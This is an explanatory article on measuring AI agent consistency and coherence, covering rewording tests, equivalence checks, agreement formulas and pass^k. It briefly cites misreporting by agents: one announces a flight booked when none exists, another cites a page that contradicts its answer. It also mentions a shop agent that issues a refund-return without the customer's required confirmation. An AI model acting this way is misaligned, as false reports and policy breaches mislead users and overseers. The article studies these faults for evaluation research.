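# Consistency and coherence as measures of AI agent reliability

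## What are consistency and coherence, and how do they differ from accuracy?

An AI agent is a language model that works through several steps with tools, such as web search, code or a database, before it answers. Developers usually grade agents by accuracy, the share of tasks an agent gets right. Consistency and coherence are separate properties. An agent is consistent if it gives the same answer when someone repeats or slightly rewords a question. It is coherent if its conclusions do not contradict the material it retrieved or the reasoning it wrote down. Researchers measure both because an average over a test set is a poor guide to how far a person should depend on a single answer.

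### One question in two wordings

Suppose one user asks a research agent which network the television series *Homeland* originally aired on, and another asks which network it premiered on. The correct answer to both is Showtime. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, tested this pair of phrasings on language models much simpler than today's agents. Changing "originally aired" to "premiered" is a rewording, a change to the prompt that is meant to keep the question exactly the same. A rewording is one kind of perturbation, which is any deliberate small change to the prompt or the working environment, such as a typo or a renamed database field.

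A run is one complete attempt by an agent at one task, and its trajectory is the sequence of actions the agent takes. In a run on the *Homeland* question, the agent might send a search query, open two of the results and write its answer. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) defines this sequence formally as a trace, a list of tool calls, each with a tool name and its arguments, followed by the final text. Two runs can therefore match in their tool names (search, open, open) and still differ in what they searched for. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the AI developer Anthropic, calls a run a "trial" and uses "trajectory" for the complete record, including reasoning. The guide also notes that testing an agent means testing the model together with its harness, the software that feeds the model inputs and carries out its tool calls. A consistency score applies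 to that combination, and the same model may well get a different score in another harness.

An agent's runs can differ even when the task stays the same. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) reports a test in which a working product-documentation agent answered 739 questions ten times each. The model, tools, documents and settings were fixed, but the same question could still produce different trajectories and answers. Most of this variation comes from sampling. A language model chooses each next piece of text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Setting the temperature to zero removes the sampling, but some variation remains. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) lists rounding effects in floating-point arithmetic and the changing load on a provider's servers among the remaining causes.

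An agent can magnify such differences because a slightly different query returns different pages, which shape the next query. In *DR Tulu* (2025), a paper on training research agents, two runs of GPT-4.1 with a search pipeline gave different final answers on 29.3% of 300 short-answer questions.

### Four properties that come apart

Repeat consistency is how well an agent's runs agree when the prompt is identical. Rewording consistency is how well they agree when the same question is worded differently. Coherence means that the agent's retrieved evidence, reasoning and conclusions don't contradict one another. Accuracy means that its answers match the facts, or meet whatever standard the task sets. Small variations on the *Homeland* case show how far an agent can have each of these properties without the others.

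Suppose that "originally aired" always leads the agent to an encyclopedia entry that names Showtime, while "premiered" always leads it to a news item about the series' first broadcast abroad, which names a foreign channel. The agent gives the same answer each time a wording is repeated, but never the same answer to both wordings. It has perfect repeat consistency and no rewording consistency, so a test that only repeated prompts would miss the fault.

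An agent can easily be consistent across rewordings without being accurate. If it finds the same mistaken page however the question is worded, it will name the same wrong network each time. As an extreme case, Elazar and colleagues built a rule that ignores the subject of the question and always gives the most common answer for that type of fact. It was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate. *ChiProgramBench* (2026) tests whether agents can rebuild a circuit from experiments on its pins. Two of the models, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max, showed only small gaps between their two runs because each model scored near zero on both.

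However, rewording consistency depends on repeat consistency. If an agent names Showtime in eight runs out of ten and another network in the other two, regardless of wording, then two runs picked at random will often disagree, whether their prompts are the same or different. The agent will look inconsistent across wordings even though the wording has no effect on its answers.

An agent can be coherent but inaccurate if it faithfully reports an incorrect source. It can also be coherent but inconsistent if two runs find conflicting pages and the agent faithfully reports the one it found each time. An answer can also be accurate but incoherent, which is more awkward for anyone who checks citations. For example, an agent might open the page that names the foreign channel, answer "Showtime" from what the model memorised in training, and cite the page anyway. An accuracy test would pass this answer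 even though the cited page contradicts it.

Anthropic describes a similar gap for agents that act rather than report. A flight-booking agent may end with a message that the flight is booked when the airline's database contains no reservation.

An agent can be more consistent at one level of its work than at another. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026) compares ten reports that one commercial research agent produced from the same prompt. It uses the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items in the two sets combined. The median was about 0.12 for the organisations, AI models and other entities that the reports mentioned, and just over 0.01 for the web addresses they cited. The agent was much more consistent in its choice of topics than in its choice of sources, although exact matching of addresses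 is a strict test because two different pages can contain the same fact.

### Equal accuracy, unequal consistency

An agent can also be accurate without being consistent. On a test of 100 tasks, Agent A solves the same 80 on every run and fails the same 20. Agent B has an 80% chance of solving each task, independently on every run. Both average 80% accuracy, but Agent B is inconsistent because the tasks it solves change from run to run.

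If each agent runs every task twice, agent A's two runs agree on pass or fail for 100% of tasks. For agent B, both runs pass with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both fail with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so they agree on 68% of tasks. On about 32 tasks in 100, one run passes and the other fails.

Two common measures pull the agents further apart. The first, pass^k, is the probability that all of k runs on a task succeed, and pass@k is the probability that at least one does. For an agent with a 75% success rate, Anthropic puts pass^3 at about 42%. For A and B, with five runs:

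| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Two runs agree on pass or fail | 100% | 68% |
| All five runs pass (pass^5) | 80% | 33% |
| At least one of five runs passes (pass@5) | 80% | 99.97% |

Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, made the same comparison with reworded problems instead of repeated runs, using three patterns of behaviour that each gave 80% accuracy. They showed that agreement is lowest when every problem has the same success rate, as with agent B, so the lowest possible agreement at 80% accuracy is 68%. Real models fall between this minimum and full agreement. An agent that always solves 60 of 100 tasks and has an even chance on each of the other 40 also scores 80%, and its runs agree on 80% of tasks.

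The floor on consistency rises with accuracy, and is already 98% at 99% accuracy. This partly supports the objection that agents will become consistent without separate effort once they are good enough. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this holds as accuracy approaches 100%, but they answer that current agents are far from that limit on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep writing harder tests as agents improve.

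They also argue that predictable failures are easier to manage. A team can debug a fixed set of failing tasks or send them to a person. A refund agent that approves a request on three attempts and denies the same request on two others exposes its company to complaints and possibly to legal liability. This argument holds only if somebody has found out which 20 tasks agent A fails. Agent B is arguably the better tool when a correct result is easy to recognise, such as a program that must pass a set of tests, because five attempts will almost always include a success.

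Agreement on pass or fail is also a coarse measure, because two failures count as agreement even when the wrong answers differ. Agent A could give a new wrong answer on each run of its 20 failing tasks and still reach 100%. Its pairwise agreement, the share of pairs of answers to the same question that match, would then be 80%. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), six research agents each answered 50 closed questions twice, and their pass-or-fail outcomes agreed in 94% to 100% of cases. That looks far more consistent than the result in *DR Tulu*, where 29.3% of answers differed. Part of the gap may arise because one study compared outcomes and the other compared answers, though the agents and questions were different too.

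A person or program must decide whether two answers match or whether a run solved its task. For free text, researchers often use a language model, called a model judge, to make these decisions. The judge's decisions vary slightly. In *DR Tulu*, one judge graded the same set of trajectories twice and gave scores of 67.67 and 66.33.

### Consistency as one part of reliability

Reliability is how far people can depend on an agent in use. Engineers define it more strictly as the probability that a system performs its function without failure for a specified period under specified conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can yet compute this probability for agents, because researchers have not agreed on what counts as a failure, what mix of requests an agent will face, or under which conditions the guarantee should hold. As a working substitute, they propose four dimensions drawn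 from practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries.

Their first dimension, consistency, is repeatable behaviour under identical conditions. It covers outcomes, trajectories and the resources an agent uses, since a request that costs fifty times more on one run than on another is hard to budget for. Robustness is stable performance when conditions change, such as when a tool fails, a database returns its fields in a new order, or a user phrases the request differently. Predictability means that the agent's stated confidence tracks its success, so that a user knows when to check its work. The fourth dimension, safety, concerns how often an agent breaks its rules and how much harm follows. They keep safety out of the overall score because an average would hide a rare catastrophe.

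In this scheme, consistency corresponds only to repeat consistency, and rewording falls under robustness. Testing an agent with both "Cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" would measure its prompt robustness. Prompt robustness also differs from rewording consistency because it compares overall accuracy on the reworded prompts with accuracy on the originals. An agent that failed 20 tasks it had solved with the original prompts, and solved 20 it had failed, would count as fully robust even though its result had changed on 40 tasks.

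The scheme has no separate dimension for coherence, and none of its twelve metrics directly compares a conclusion with the evidence behind it. The closest established practice is the groundedness check that Anthropic recommends for research agents, which verifies that the retrieved sources support the agent's claims.

In *New Paper*, a plain-language account of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write that accuracy concerns how often an agent fails, while reliability concerns how it fails. The full study found that across 15 models, reliability improved only slightly over a period in which accuracy rose quickly.

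### Early tests and rival definitions

Consistency testing of language models is older than agents. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a testing method that borrows from software engineering. Its invariance tests change something that should not matter and check that the prediction stays the same. Its directional tests make a change that should shift the prediction in a known direction. When the researchers swapped place names in tweets about airlines, a commercial Google sentiment model failed 20.8% of the tests. Both kinds of test check the relation between two outputs without needing a correct answer, so they are easy to run on new material but cannot show whether a consistent answer is correct.

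A year later, Elazar and colleagues applied the idea to factual knowledge. They collected 328 phrasings for 38 types of fact, defined consistency as unchanged behaviour when the input is reworded without changing its meaning, and measured accuracy separately. BERT-large, an early language model, was 48.1% accurate and gave matching answers to 61.1% of pairs of phrasings, but it was right under every phrasing for only 29.5% of facts. People seem to show the opposite pattern. In *Accurate, yet inconsistent?* (2021), human annotators were highly consistent even on several tasks where they were less accurate than the models tested.

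Both of these early methods checked whether predictions were identical, which doesn't work when a model answers in sentences. In *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*, Raj, Rosati and Majumdar (2022) instead tested whether two answers mean the same thing. They found no correlation between consistency and accuracy, but they calculated this on only one model, which is tiny by present standards.

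*Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed research since 2019 and found no common definition of consistency; some researchers invent their own and others give none. Under logical definitions, a model should not, for instance, affirm both a statement and its negation, and it should accept that X implies Z if it accepts that X implies Y and Y implies Z. Semantic consistency means giving the same answer to prompts with the same meaning, which is the property that rewording consistency measures. Factual consistency usually means that a summary does not contradict its source document, which makes it closer to coherence. Researchers also study moral consistency and whether a model's explanations stay stable across similar inputs.

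The survey also distinguishes tests that vary the input from tests that draw several outputs from the same input. It warns that a high sampling temperature in the second kind can make a model look less consistent than it normally is.

Most work on agents uses the narrow definition of consistency. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) defines it as reproducible results under identical conditions. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) applies the term to whole trajectories and states explicitly that an agent can fail consistently. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) instead measures whether an agent uses the same strategy across different tasks. An agent that always looks up *Homeland* in an encyclopedia, but always looks up the next series in news archives, would do well under the narrow definition and badly under this one.

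## How can a prompt be reworded without changing the question?

Researchers who test rewording consistency usually have a language model write the rewordings, because a benchmark may contain hundreds of questions, each needing several versions. If a rewording changes the question, an agent that answers every version correctly will look inconsistent.

### Kinds of perturbation

The table applies the common kinds of change to one prompt about *Homeland*. The correct answer is Showtime in every row except the last.

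| Change | Resulting prompt |
|---|---|
| None | Homeland is an American series. It ran from 2011 to 2020. Which network did it originally air on? |
| Paraphrase | Which network first showed the American series Homeland, which ran from 2011 to 2020? |
| Synonyms | Homeland is an American series. It lasted from 2011 to 2020. Which network did it originally appear on? |
| Back-translation | Homeland is an American series. It ran from 2011 until 2020. On which station did it originally run? |
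| Reordering | It ran from 2011 to 2020. Homeland is an American series. Which network did it originally air on? |
| Formatting | • Homeland is an American series • It ran from 2011 to 2020 • Question: which network did it originally air on? |
| Typing noise | Homelnd is an Amercian series. It ran from 2011 to 2020. Which netwrok did it originaly air on? |
| Irrelevant text | Homeland is an American series. It ran from 2011 to 2020. My sister prefers comedies. Which network did it originally air on? |
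| Controlled variant | Breaking Bad is an American series. It ran from 2008 to 2013. Which network did it originally air on? |

To paraphrase a prompt, a model rewrites all of it. The instruction can be very short. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) asked a model for five paraphrases at a time, "preserving the original meaning and avoiding negations". Back-translation translates the prompt into another language and back into English, which tends to change sentence structure and vocabulary. In the table, "network" has become "station", which a strict reader might take to mean a local broadcaster.

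Simple rules are enough to change a prompt's order or layout. *AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) shuffles the statements in a prompt without moving the question, turns statements into bullet points, or inserts an irrelevant sentence from a fixed list. A program then confirms that every number, unit and question word is still there. The reordered prompt in the table would pass this check, even though "it" now comes before the name it refers to.

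The word "noise" has no settled meaning in this literature. Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, define noise injection as adding irrelevant text, but their example of noise contains typing errors. Their example also shows that typing errors can change the task. The original prompt describes a bug in how a web-programming function handles the characters "&lt". The random errors misspell the function's name and delete the ampersand from the expected output, so the altered prompt specifies the wrong result. An agent that had solved the original task failed this version.

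### Variants that should change the answer

A controlled variant replaces a name or number so that the correct answer changes in a known way. For example, if a question about a Showtime series is changed to ask about *Breaking Bad*, which aired on AMC, an agent that still answers "Showtime" has failed. GSM-Symbolic, a 2025 test by Mirzadeh and colleagues, changes the numbers in school mathematics problems. Contrast sets, which Gardner and colleagues introduced in 2020, pair each test item with a slightly altered one to check whether the model's decision changes when it should.

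Rewordings and controlled variants catch opposite faults. Only the last row of the table would expose an agent that answered "Showtime" to every question about television. Agreement is the right measure for rewordings, but each controlled variant needs its own answer key. A test that pooled the two would count correct changes of answer as inconsistency. A drop in accuracy on controlled variants is also harder to interpret, because the new question may be more difficult. An agent could know where *Homeland* aired but never have come across a more obscure series.

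### Checking that two wordings are equivalent

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Checking entailment in both directions catches details that a rewording has added or dropped. "Which American network originally aired Homeland in 2011?" contains everything in "Which network originally aired Homeland?" but adds "American" and "in 2011", so the pair fails. Entailment is a relation between statements, so a classifier's entailment score for two questions is only a proxy.

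In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) combined this check with several others in a study of models without tools. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and a filter removed any whose word overlap with the original was 80% or more of the shorter text. The researchers kept a remaining paraphrase only if GPT-4.1-mini judged that it asked for the same information and a separate classifier found that it and the original entailed each other.

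As a side effect, the word filter excludes small changes of wording. For example, it would reject "Which network did Homeland premiere on?" because five of its six words (83%) also appear in "Which network did Homeland originally air on?". The study therefore covers fairly large changes of wording and provides little evidence about the smallest ones.

Human annotators then reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the pipeline in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset. Even a small error rate adds up when each question has several rewordings. If 4% of rewordings change the question and each question has five, about 18% of questions will have at least one faulty rewording (1 − 0.96⁵ ≈ 0.18). This matters most for measures that count a question as inconsistent if any one answer differs. Faghih and colleagues report that stricter validation with several judges left their conclusions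 unchanged.

*Brittlebench* (2026) gives a much lower failure rate. Its model judge found that only five of 2,400 perturbed questions (about 0.2%) had lost information needed for the answer. But the judge and human experts disagreed on 6% of the cases they both assessed, so the true rate could be considerably higher. The standard is also looser, since a question can keep all the needed information and still shift in emphasis.

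Other common figures are easy to misread. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), three annotators judged whether pairs of prompts required the same task, and their kappa was 0.78. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement. The figure means that the annotators largely agreed with each other, not that they accepted 78% of the pairs. The prompts also had an average similarity of 0.93, calculated by comparing numerical representations of their meaning. Such scores are weak evidence of equivalence because changing one word can change the answer while leaving the score high.

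Some researchers generate rewrites using methods that preserve meaning, so they don't have to check for equivalence afterwards. *LGMT* (2026) derives its rewrites from rules of formal logic. For instance, "Every series on this list aired on Showtime" is equivalent to "No series on this list failed to air on Showtime". This approach probably offers the strongest guarantee available, but it only works for questions that translate cleanly into logic.

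For agents that act, *ReliabilityBench* (2026) treats two task descriptions as equivalent if they should lead to the same end state, such as a booked meeting, even if the agent takes different steps or phrases its reply differently. This standard is practical, but someone still has to decide which end state each description calls for.

### When a different answer is legitimate

That decision is difficult when a request is ambiguous. Kim, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*, tested agents in ALFWorld, a simulated household that the agent explores through text. They turned 226 instructions into 6,554 paraphrases of 29 types. For example, they reworded "put a book in sidetable" as "is the book in the sidetable yet?".

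Suppose an agent receives four wordings that are plainly commands, plus this question. It moves the book after each command, but when it gets the question, it looks at the table and answers "no". Six of the ten pairs of runs match, so pairwise agreement is 60%. The agent followed the literal meaning of every wording, but the benchmark counts its answer to the question as a failure because the designers meant the question as an indirect request. A person might well treat the question as a request if it came from a housemate, but the same words from someone checking on progress would call for a yes or no.

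Replacing "book" with "novel" raises a different problem. By design, each description fits only one kind of object in the household, but the agent doesn't know this when it starts. If it finds an object labelled "book", it may reasonably keep looking for one labelled "novel".

However, ambiguity probably doesn't explain most of the failures. Rewording the instructions lowered success rates by 21% to 52%, mainly because of object synonyms. When Kim and colleagues gave models of about 7 billion parameters the full list of object labels, the models matched nearly 80% of the synonyms correctly, so they could usually interpret a synonym even when they failed to pick up the object.

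The same problem arises with question-answering agents. "What channel was Homeland on?" doesn't specify a country, and the series aired on Showtime in the United States and Channel 4 in Britain. A paraphrase that asks where it "originally aired" narrows the answer to Showtime, while one that asks where people could watch it allows both. Test designers can remove such questions before rewording them, or list every acceptable answer. Otherwise, they will blame the agent for an ambiguity in the question.

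### Paraphrasing a paraphrase

Changes in meaning can also build up over repeated paraphrases. Raj and colleagues took 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports that an agent must fix in the code. A model paraphrased each report, then paraphrased the result, for 3, 6 or 10 passes in total. Accuracy fell gradually as the number of passes increased, though the researchers plot the decline without stating the values. They say the reports kept their meaning at every length, and conclude that the decline reflects the agent's sensitivity to its input.

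Some of their rewordings may change the meaning. In one report, a function originally "does not support" a setting. After three passes it "is not compatible with" the setting, after six it "does not work correctly with" it, and after ten it "does not currently consider" it. These phrases are close, but "does not support" suggests a missing feature, while "does not work correctly with" suggests a faulty one. A chain of back-translations changed the meaning more. In the original, a function "yields multiple times for the same file", where "yields" is a technical term in Python. After six round trips, the function "generates the same file multiple times", which could mean that it writes the file repeatedly.

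Either brittleness or drift in meaning could produce a gradual decline. A brittle agent may do worse as the text moves away from familiar phrasing, especially if the original report was in its training data. Changes in meaning would also accumulate. If each rewording preserved the task with probability 0.98, the task would still be the same after three rewordings 94% of the time, after six 89% and after ten 82%. SWE-bench grades every attempt with tests written for the original bug, so an agent that correctly fixed the slightly different problem described in a reworded prompt would fail.

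A blind review would help separate drift from brittleness. Programmers who did not know the agent's results would compare each ten-pass report with its original and decide whether the same fix would satisfy both. Researchers would then recalculate accuracy on only the approved tasks. Suppose the agent solves 35 of the 50 original tasks but only 28 after ten passes, and the reviewers reject eight of the rewritten reports. If its score on the remaining 42 tasks falls from 30 to 28, most of the loss came from drift, whereas a fall from 30 to 24 would mean most of it came from brittleness. The researchers would need several runs per task, because with so few tasks a difference of two could easily be chance.

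Raj and colleagues did not report such a review. They acknowledge in their limitations that subtle shifts in meaning could violate equivalence and that this is hard to validate. Two other examples in their paper support this concern. One rewording replaces "maroon" with "burgundy" in a request for colour codes, but the two colours have different codes. Another changes "When was the Declaration of Independence signed?" to "At what time was the signing...?", which could mean the hour. This second change should not have affected the score, because the only available tool calculated people's ages and the agent was not supposed to use it under either wording.

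### Wording against layout

Zhang and Guo asked whether changes of wording disturb agents more than changes of presentation. They tested ten models on school mathematics, competition mathematics and questions that require evidence from several documents. Each model was tested with chain-of-thought, where it only wrote out its reasoning, and with ReAct, where it alternated reasoning with actions. Only the ReAct half therefore tested agents in the strict sense. This gave 60 configurations, and eight more used other models to write the paraphrases. The tests covered 1,530 original questions and about 11,150 altered versions in total.

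For each kind of change, the inconsistency rate is the share of questions on which the agent's answer differs from its own answer to the original prompt. The main result is the difference between two averages:

gap = average rate for paraphrases and synonyms − average rate for reordering, formatting and irrelevant text

For example, suppose paraphrases change 30% of answers and synonyms change 20%, an average of 25%. If reordering changes 10%, formatting 4% and irrelevant text 16%, their average is 10%, and the gap between the two averages is 15 percentage points.

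The gap averaged 19.69 points across the 68 configurations and was positive in 64 of them. Zhang and Guo matched the two groups by how many characters each change altered, so the gap doesn't simply reflect heavier editing. In 1,800 runs with an additional model, changes of wording left the agents' first action much the same, but their reasoning diverged from the second step onward. The disturbance lasted only 0.17 steps longer than it did with changes of presentation.

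The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, wrote most of the paraphrases and synonyms, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model checked them. Rules produced the layout changes, so those were far less likely to alter the question. Faulty paraphrasing may therefore explain some of the gap. Excluding the Qwen models from those tested lowers the average gap to 11.10 points over 48 configurations, which implies an average of about 40 points for the 20 Qwen configurations.

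The follow-up checks gave even weaker evidence. Zhang and Guo had predicted that the gap would appear when capable models worked on manageable tasks, but in a held-out model it averaged just 1.08 points over four configurations. When a judge from another model family re-examined 1,486 decisions, its kappa with the original judge was 0.50, and the gap was positive in only 20 of 36 configurations. Wording probably matters more than layout for many of these models, but these results don't justify applying the 20-point figure to other agents.

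### Eight transformations of one problem

de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, used a broader set of changes. They gave seven models 19 science and mathematics problems in eight versions each. Although the paper calls the models agents, each one answered in a single response without tools, so the results belong with those on plain models.

Three of the versions were the unchanged problem, a paraphrase and a reordering of the facts. Two others changed the length. The longer *Homeland* prompt might explain what a network is, and the shorter one might be only "Homeland's original network?". Two more added a setting, such as a media-history exam or a licensing report for a business. The last added a contrast with another situation, such as a reminder that some series first appear on streaming services.

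De Zarzà and colleagues describe the contrast as a control that does not strictly preserve meaning, but they include it in their overall robustness scores. It was the only change that lowered every model's average score, by between 0.088 and 0.449 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The academic and business settings made little difference to most models.

These scores measure how closely a solution resembles a reference solution in meaning, so a solution with one wrong number could still score well. The study counts a response as stable if its score changes by less than 0.05. Qwen3-30B was the most stable model, at 79.6%, compared with 69.7% for the much larger Qwen3-235B. Only the Qwen3 results clearly support the paper's conclusion that larger models within a family are more fragile. In the gpt-oss family, the larger model was stable in 64.5% of cases and the smaller in 27.0%. In the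 Hermes family, the larger model was stable more often, but its scores changed more on average.

The researchers also ran each version only once, with sampling on. They included the unchanged problem to show how much scores vary by chance, but measuring this normally takes at least two runs of the same prompt.

### Do generated paraphrases resemble real users?

Users writing their own prompts choose which details of a need to mention, while a model paraphrasing a prompt starts from a finished sentence. SparkToro, an audience-research company, asked 142 people to write a prompt about headphones for a family member who travels. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*, the average similarity of their prompts was 0.081. The *Prompt Lottery* paraphrases scored 0.93, though the two studies may not have used the same scale.

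SparkToro ran the study with Gumshoe.ai, which sells tools that track how often AI systems mention a brand and so benefits from the finding that such mentions are measurable. Co-author Patrick O'Donnell is Gumshoe.ai's co-founder and chief technology officer, according to Search Engine Land. Rand Fishkin of SparkToro disclosed the partnership and said he had expected tracking to prove pointless. The study has not been peer reviewed.

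Faghih and colleagues call their paraphrases a conservative lower bound on the variety of real queries, and expect real users to expose at least as much instability. That is plausible, but the headphone prompts are not strictly rewordings. One person may mention a budget and another noise cancellation, and a good agent should then recommend different products. Real prompts show how much an agent's answers will vary in use, while checked paraphrases are better for testing whether wording alone causes the variation. Generated paraphrases also carry the stylistic patterns of the model that wrote them, as de Zarzà and colleagues point out, so a test that uses only one such model may miss common phrasings.

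The recommendations varied less than the prompts did. Bose, Sony, Sennheiser and Apple each appeared in 55% to 77% of the 994 responses. But even when volunteers repeated an identical prompt, ChatGPT and Google's AI search each returned the same full set of brands less than 1% of the time.

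## How is agreement between answers scored?

To compute a consistency score, a similarity function first compares pairs of answers, returning 1 for a match, 0 for a mismatch or, in some versions, a value in between. A formula then combines these values across runs and questions. Changing either the function or the formula can change the score considerably, even when the agent's answers stay the same.

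### When do two answers match?

The simplest rule is exact match, which counts two answers as agreeing if their text is identical, usually after a program removes capitalization and punctuation. This works for option letters, numbers and short names. Measures such as BLEU and ROUGE give partial credit for shared words. Embedding similarity compares embeddings, which are numerical representations of the answers' meaning. Mutual entailment checks whether each answer implies the other, the same test researchers use on rewordings. A model judge normally receives the question as well as both answers.

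Raj and colleagues allow any of these rules in their statistical framework. They require only that the score lies between 0 and 1, does not depend on the order of the two answers, and equals 1 when an answer is compared with itself.

The rules can disagree, as two pairs of answers to "Which network did Homeland originally air on?" illustrate:

| Rule | "Showtime" and "It premiered on Showtime in October 2011" | "It originally aired on Showtime" and "It originally aired on AMC" |
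|---|---|---|
| Exact match | No match | No match |
| Embedding similarity | Depends on the cut-off | Probably a match |
| Mutual entailment | No match | No match |
| Model judge | Probably a match | Probably no match |

The first two answers name the same network, but only one gives a date, so that answer entails the other but not the reverse. The other two differ only in the network they name, a change that embedding similarity often misses. With a low cut-off, an agent that named a different network on every run could therefore score as highly consistent.

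A good judge should get both pairs right, but judges can disagree on harder cases. In *PoTRE* (2026), several models graded the same answers to 100 difficult exam questions. Claude 4.5 Opus disagreed with the main judge on only two. In one of these, the answer matched the reference after replacing b with 1 − b. For instance, if b is the share of red balls in one solution and the share of blue balls in the other, b² and (1 − b)² describe the same quantity. The main judge recognised the equivalence, but Claude missed it because it favoured a literal match.

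Automatic scores can also differ from people's sense of consistency. *Estimating LLM Consistency* (2025) combined 16 scores based on the probabilities a model assigns to its own words. This combination tracked human ratings more closely than BLEU, ROUGE or a similarity score from the BERT model. The researchers chose the combination by its fit to human ratings, so some of its advantage may not carry over to new data.

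For agents that write code or make transactions, researchers can ignore the wording and compare the end state. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) does this for customer-service agents at a simulated shop and airline. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but will settle for whichever saves the most money. However the conversation goes, the agent passes if its only change to the database is the return of the bottle and its messages include the two amounts the customer asked about.

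This comparison is fast and objective, but it can miss faults in the steps the agent takes. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could issue the return without asking the customer to confirm, which breaks the shop's policy, and still pass. Tests for code have a similar gap, since two programs can pass the same tests and behave differently on inputs the tests don't cover.

### Pairwise agreement

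Once researchers have a similarity function, they can apply it to every pair of answers to a question and take the average:

pairwise agreement = sum of the similarity scores for all pairs ÷ number of pairs

If five runs give the answers A, A, A, B and C, only the three pairs of As match, out of ten possible pairs, so pairwise agreement is 3/10 = 0.30. Researchers repeat this for each question and average the results. The same method works for trajectories if the similarity function compares sequences of actions.

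Raj and colleagues point out that this average is a U-statistic, a type of estimate that averages a function over all sets of distinct observations. It is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions it averages out to the probability that two fresh answers would match, however few runs each repetition uses. Including each answer's match with itself would make the estimate biased, and in the example would raise the score to 11/25 = 0.44.

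If A is correct and the researchers compare only whether each answer passes or fails, the five results become pass, pass, pass, fail, fail. B and C now count as a match because both are wrong. Four of the ten pairs agree, so the score rises to 0.40.

Other summaries of the same five answers give different numbers. The most common answer makes up 60% of the runs, while a strict measure that requires all five to match gives 0. Some studies compare the answer to each reworded prompt only with the answer to the original. That score is 0.50 if the original produced an A, because two of the four rewordings agree with it, but 0 if the original produced the C. Pairwise agreement doesn't depend on which answer came from the original prompt.

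Pairwise agreement can also handle matches that don't form separate groups. A judge might match "Showtime in the United States and Channel 4 in Britain" with both "Showtime" and "Channel 4", but not match those two with each other. Two of the three pairs match, so pairwise agreement is 2/3. A method that sorts answers into groups would have to group the longest answer with only one of the others.

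### Outcome consistency

Rabanser and colleagues use a different formula for pass-or-fail results. If an agent's success rate on a task is p, then:

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

The score is 1 if the agent always passes or always fails, and 0 if it passes half the time. It is based on the variance of a pass-or-fail result, which is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of passing, and can't exceed 0.25. The score is 1 minus the variance divided by this maximum, or 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)².

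This is pairwise agreement on a different scale. Two independent runs both pass with probability p² and both fail with probability (1 − p)², so:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)² = 1 − 2p(1 − p)

2 × agreement − 1 = 1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

Agent B, which has an 80% chance of solving each task, has an agreement of 0.68 and an outcome consistency of 0.36. A reader who compared one agent's agreement of 0.68 with another's outcome consistency of 0.36 could easily conclude that the first agent was far more consistent, even though the two figures describe identical behaviour.

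The identity holds for the true success rate, which researchers have to estimate from a few runs. Squaring turns chance errors in either direction into a higher score. For example, an agent with p = 0.5 has a true outcome consistency of 0, but five runs can't produce exactly two and a half successes:

| Successes in five runs | Probability | Estimated outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 2/32 | 1.00 |
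| 1 or 4 | 10/32 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 20/32 | 0.04 |

The probability-weighted average is 0.20. In general, the expected bias is (1 − true score) divided by the number of runs. This agent's expected score would be 0.33 with three runs and 0.10 with ten. With five runs, agent B's expected score is about 0.49, compared with its true score of 0.36.

Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, and they note that their formula uses the biased version of the variance. The bias narrows the gaps between agents but doesn't change their expected order if every agent has the same number of runs. It matters more when the number varies. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) compares 432 agent configurations on each of four tasks, with five runs per configuration. Its outcome consistency ranges from 0.73 to 0.99 across the tasks. The study includes any configuration with at least three completed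 runs. If it used the formula above, the bias raised the scores of configurations with only three or four completed runs more than the scores of those with all five.

Researchers can remove the bias by calculating agreement over distinct pairs, doubling it and subtracting 1. If every task had five completed runs, this would reduce the lowest score from 0.73 to about 0.66. For the answers A, A, A, B and C, the original formula gives 0.04 and the corrected one gives −0.20. Individual tasks can have negative scores because low estimates on some tasks have to offset high estimates on others for the average to be unbiased.

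Before comparing published scores, it is worth checking which version of the formula each one uses. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge a mistake in the outcome consistency calculation of an earlier preprint, so papers that relied on that preprint may have copied the mistake.

### Estimating pass^k and pass@k

An agent that always fails has perfect outcome consistency but doesn't help customers. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task, for work such as customer service, where it must succeed every time. If the agent's success rate on a task is p, pass^k is pᵏ. The older measure pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

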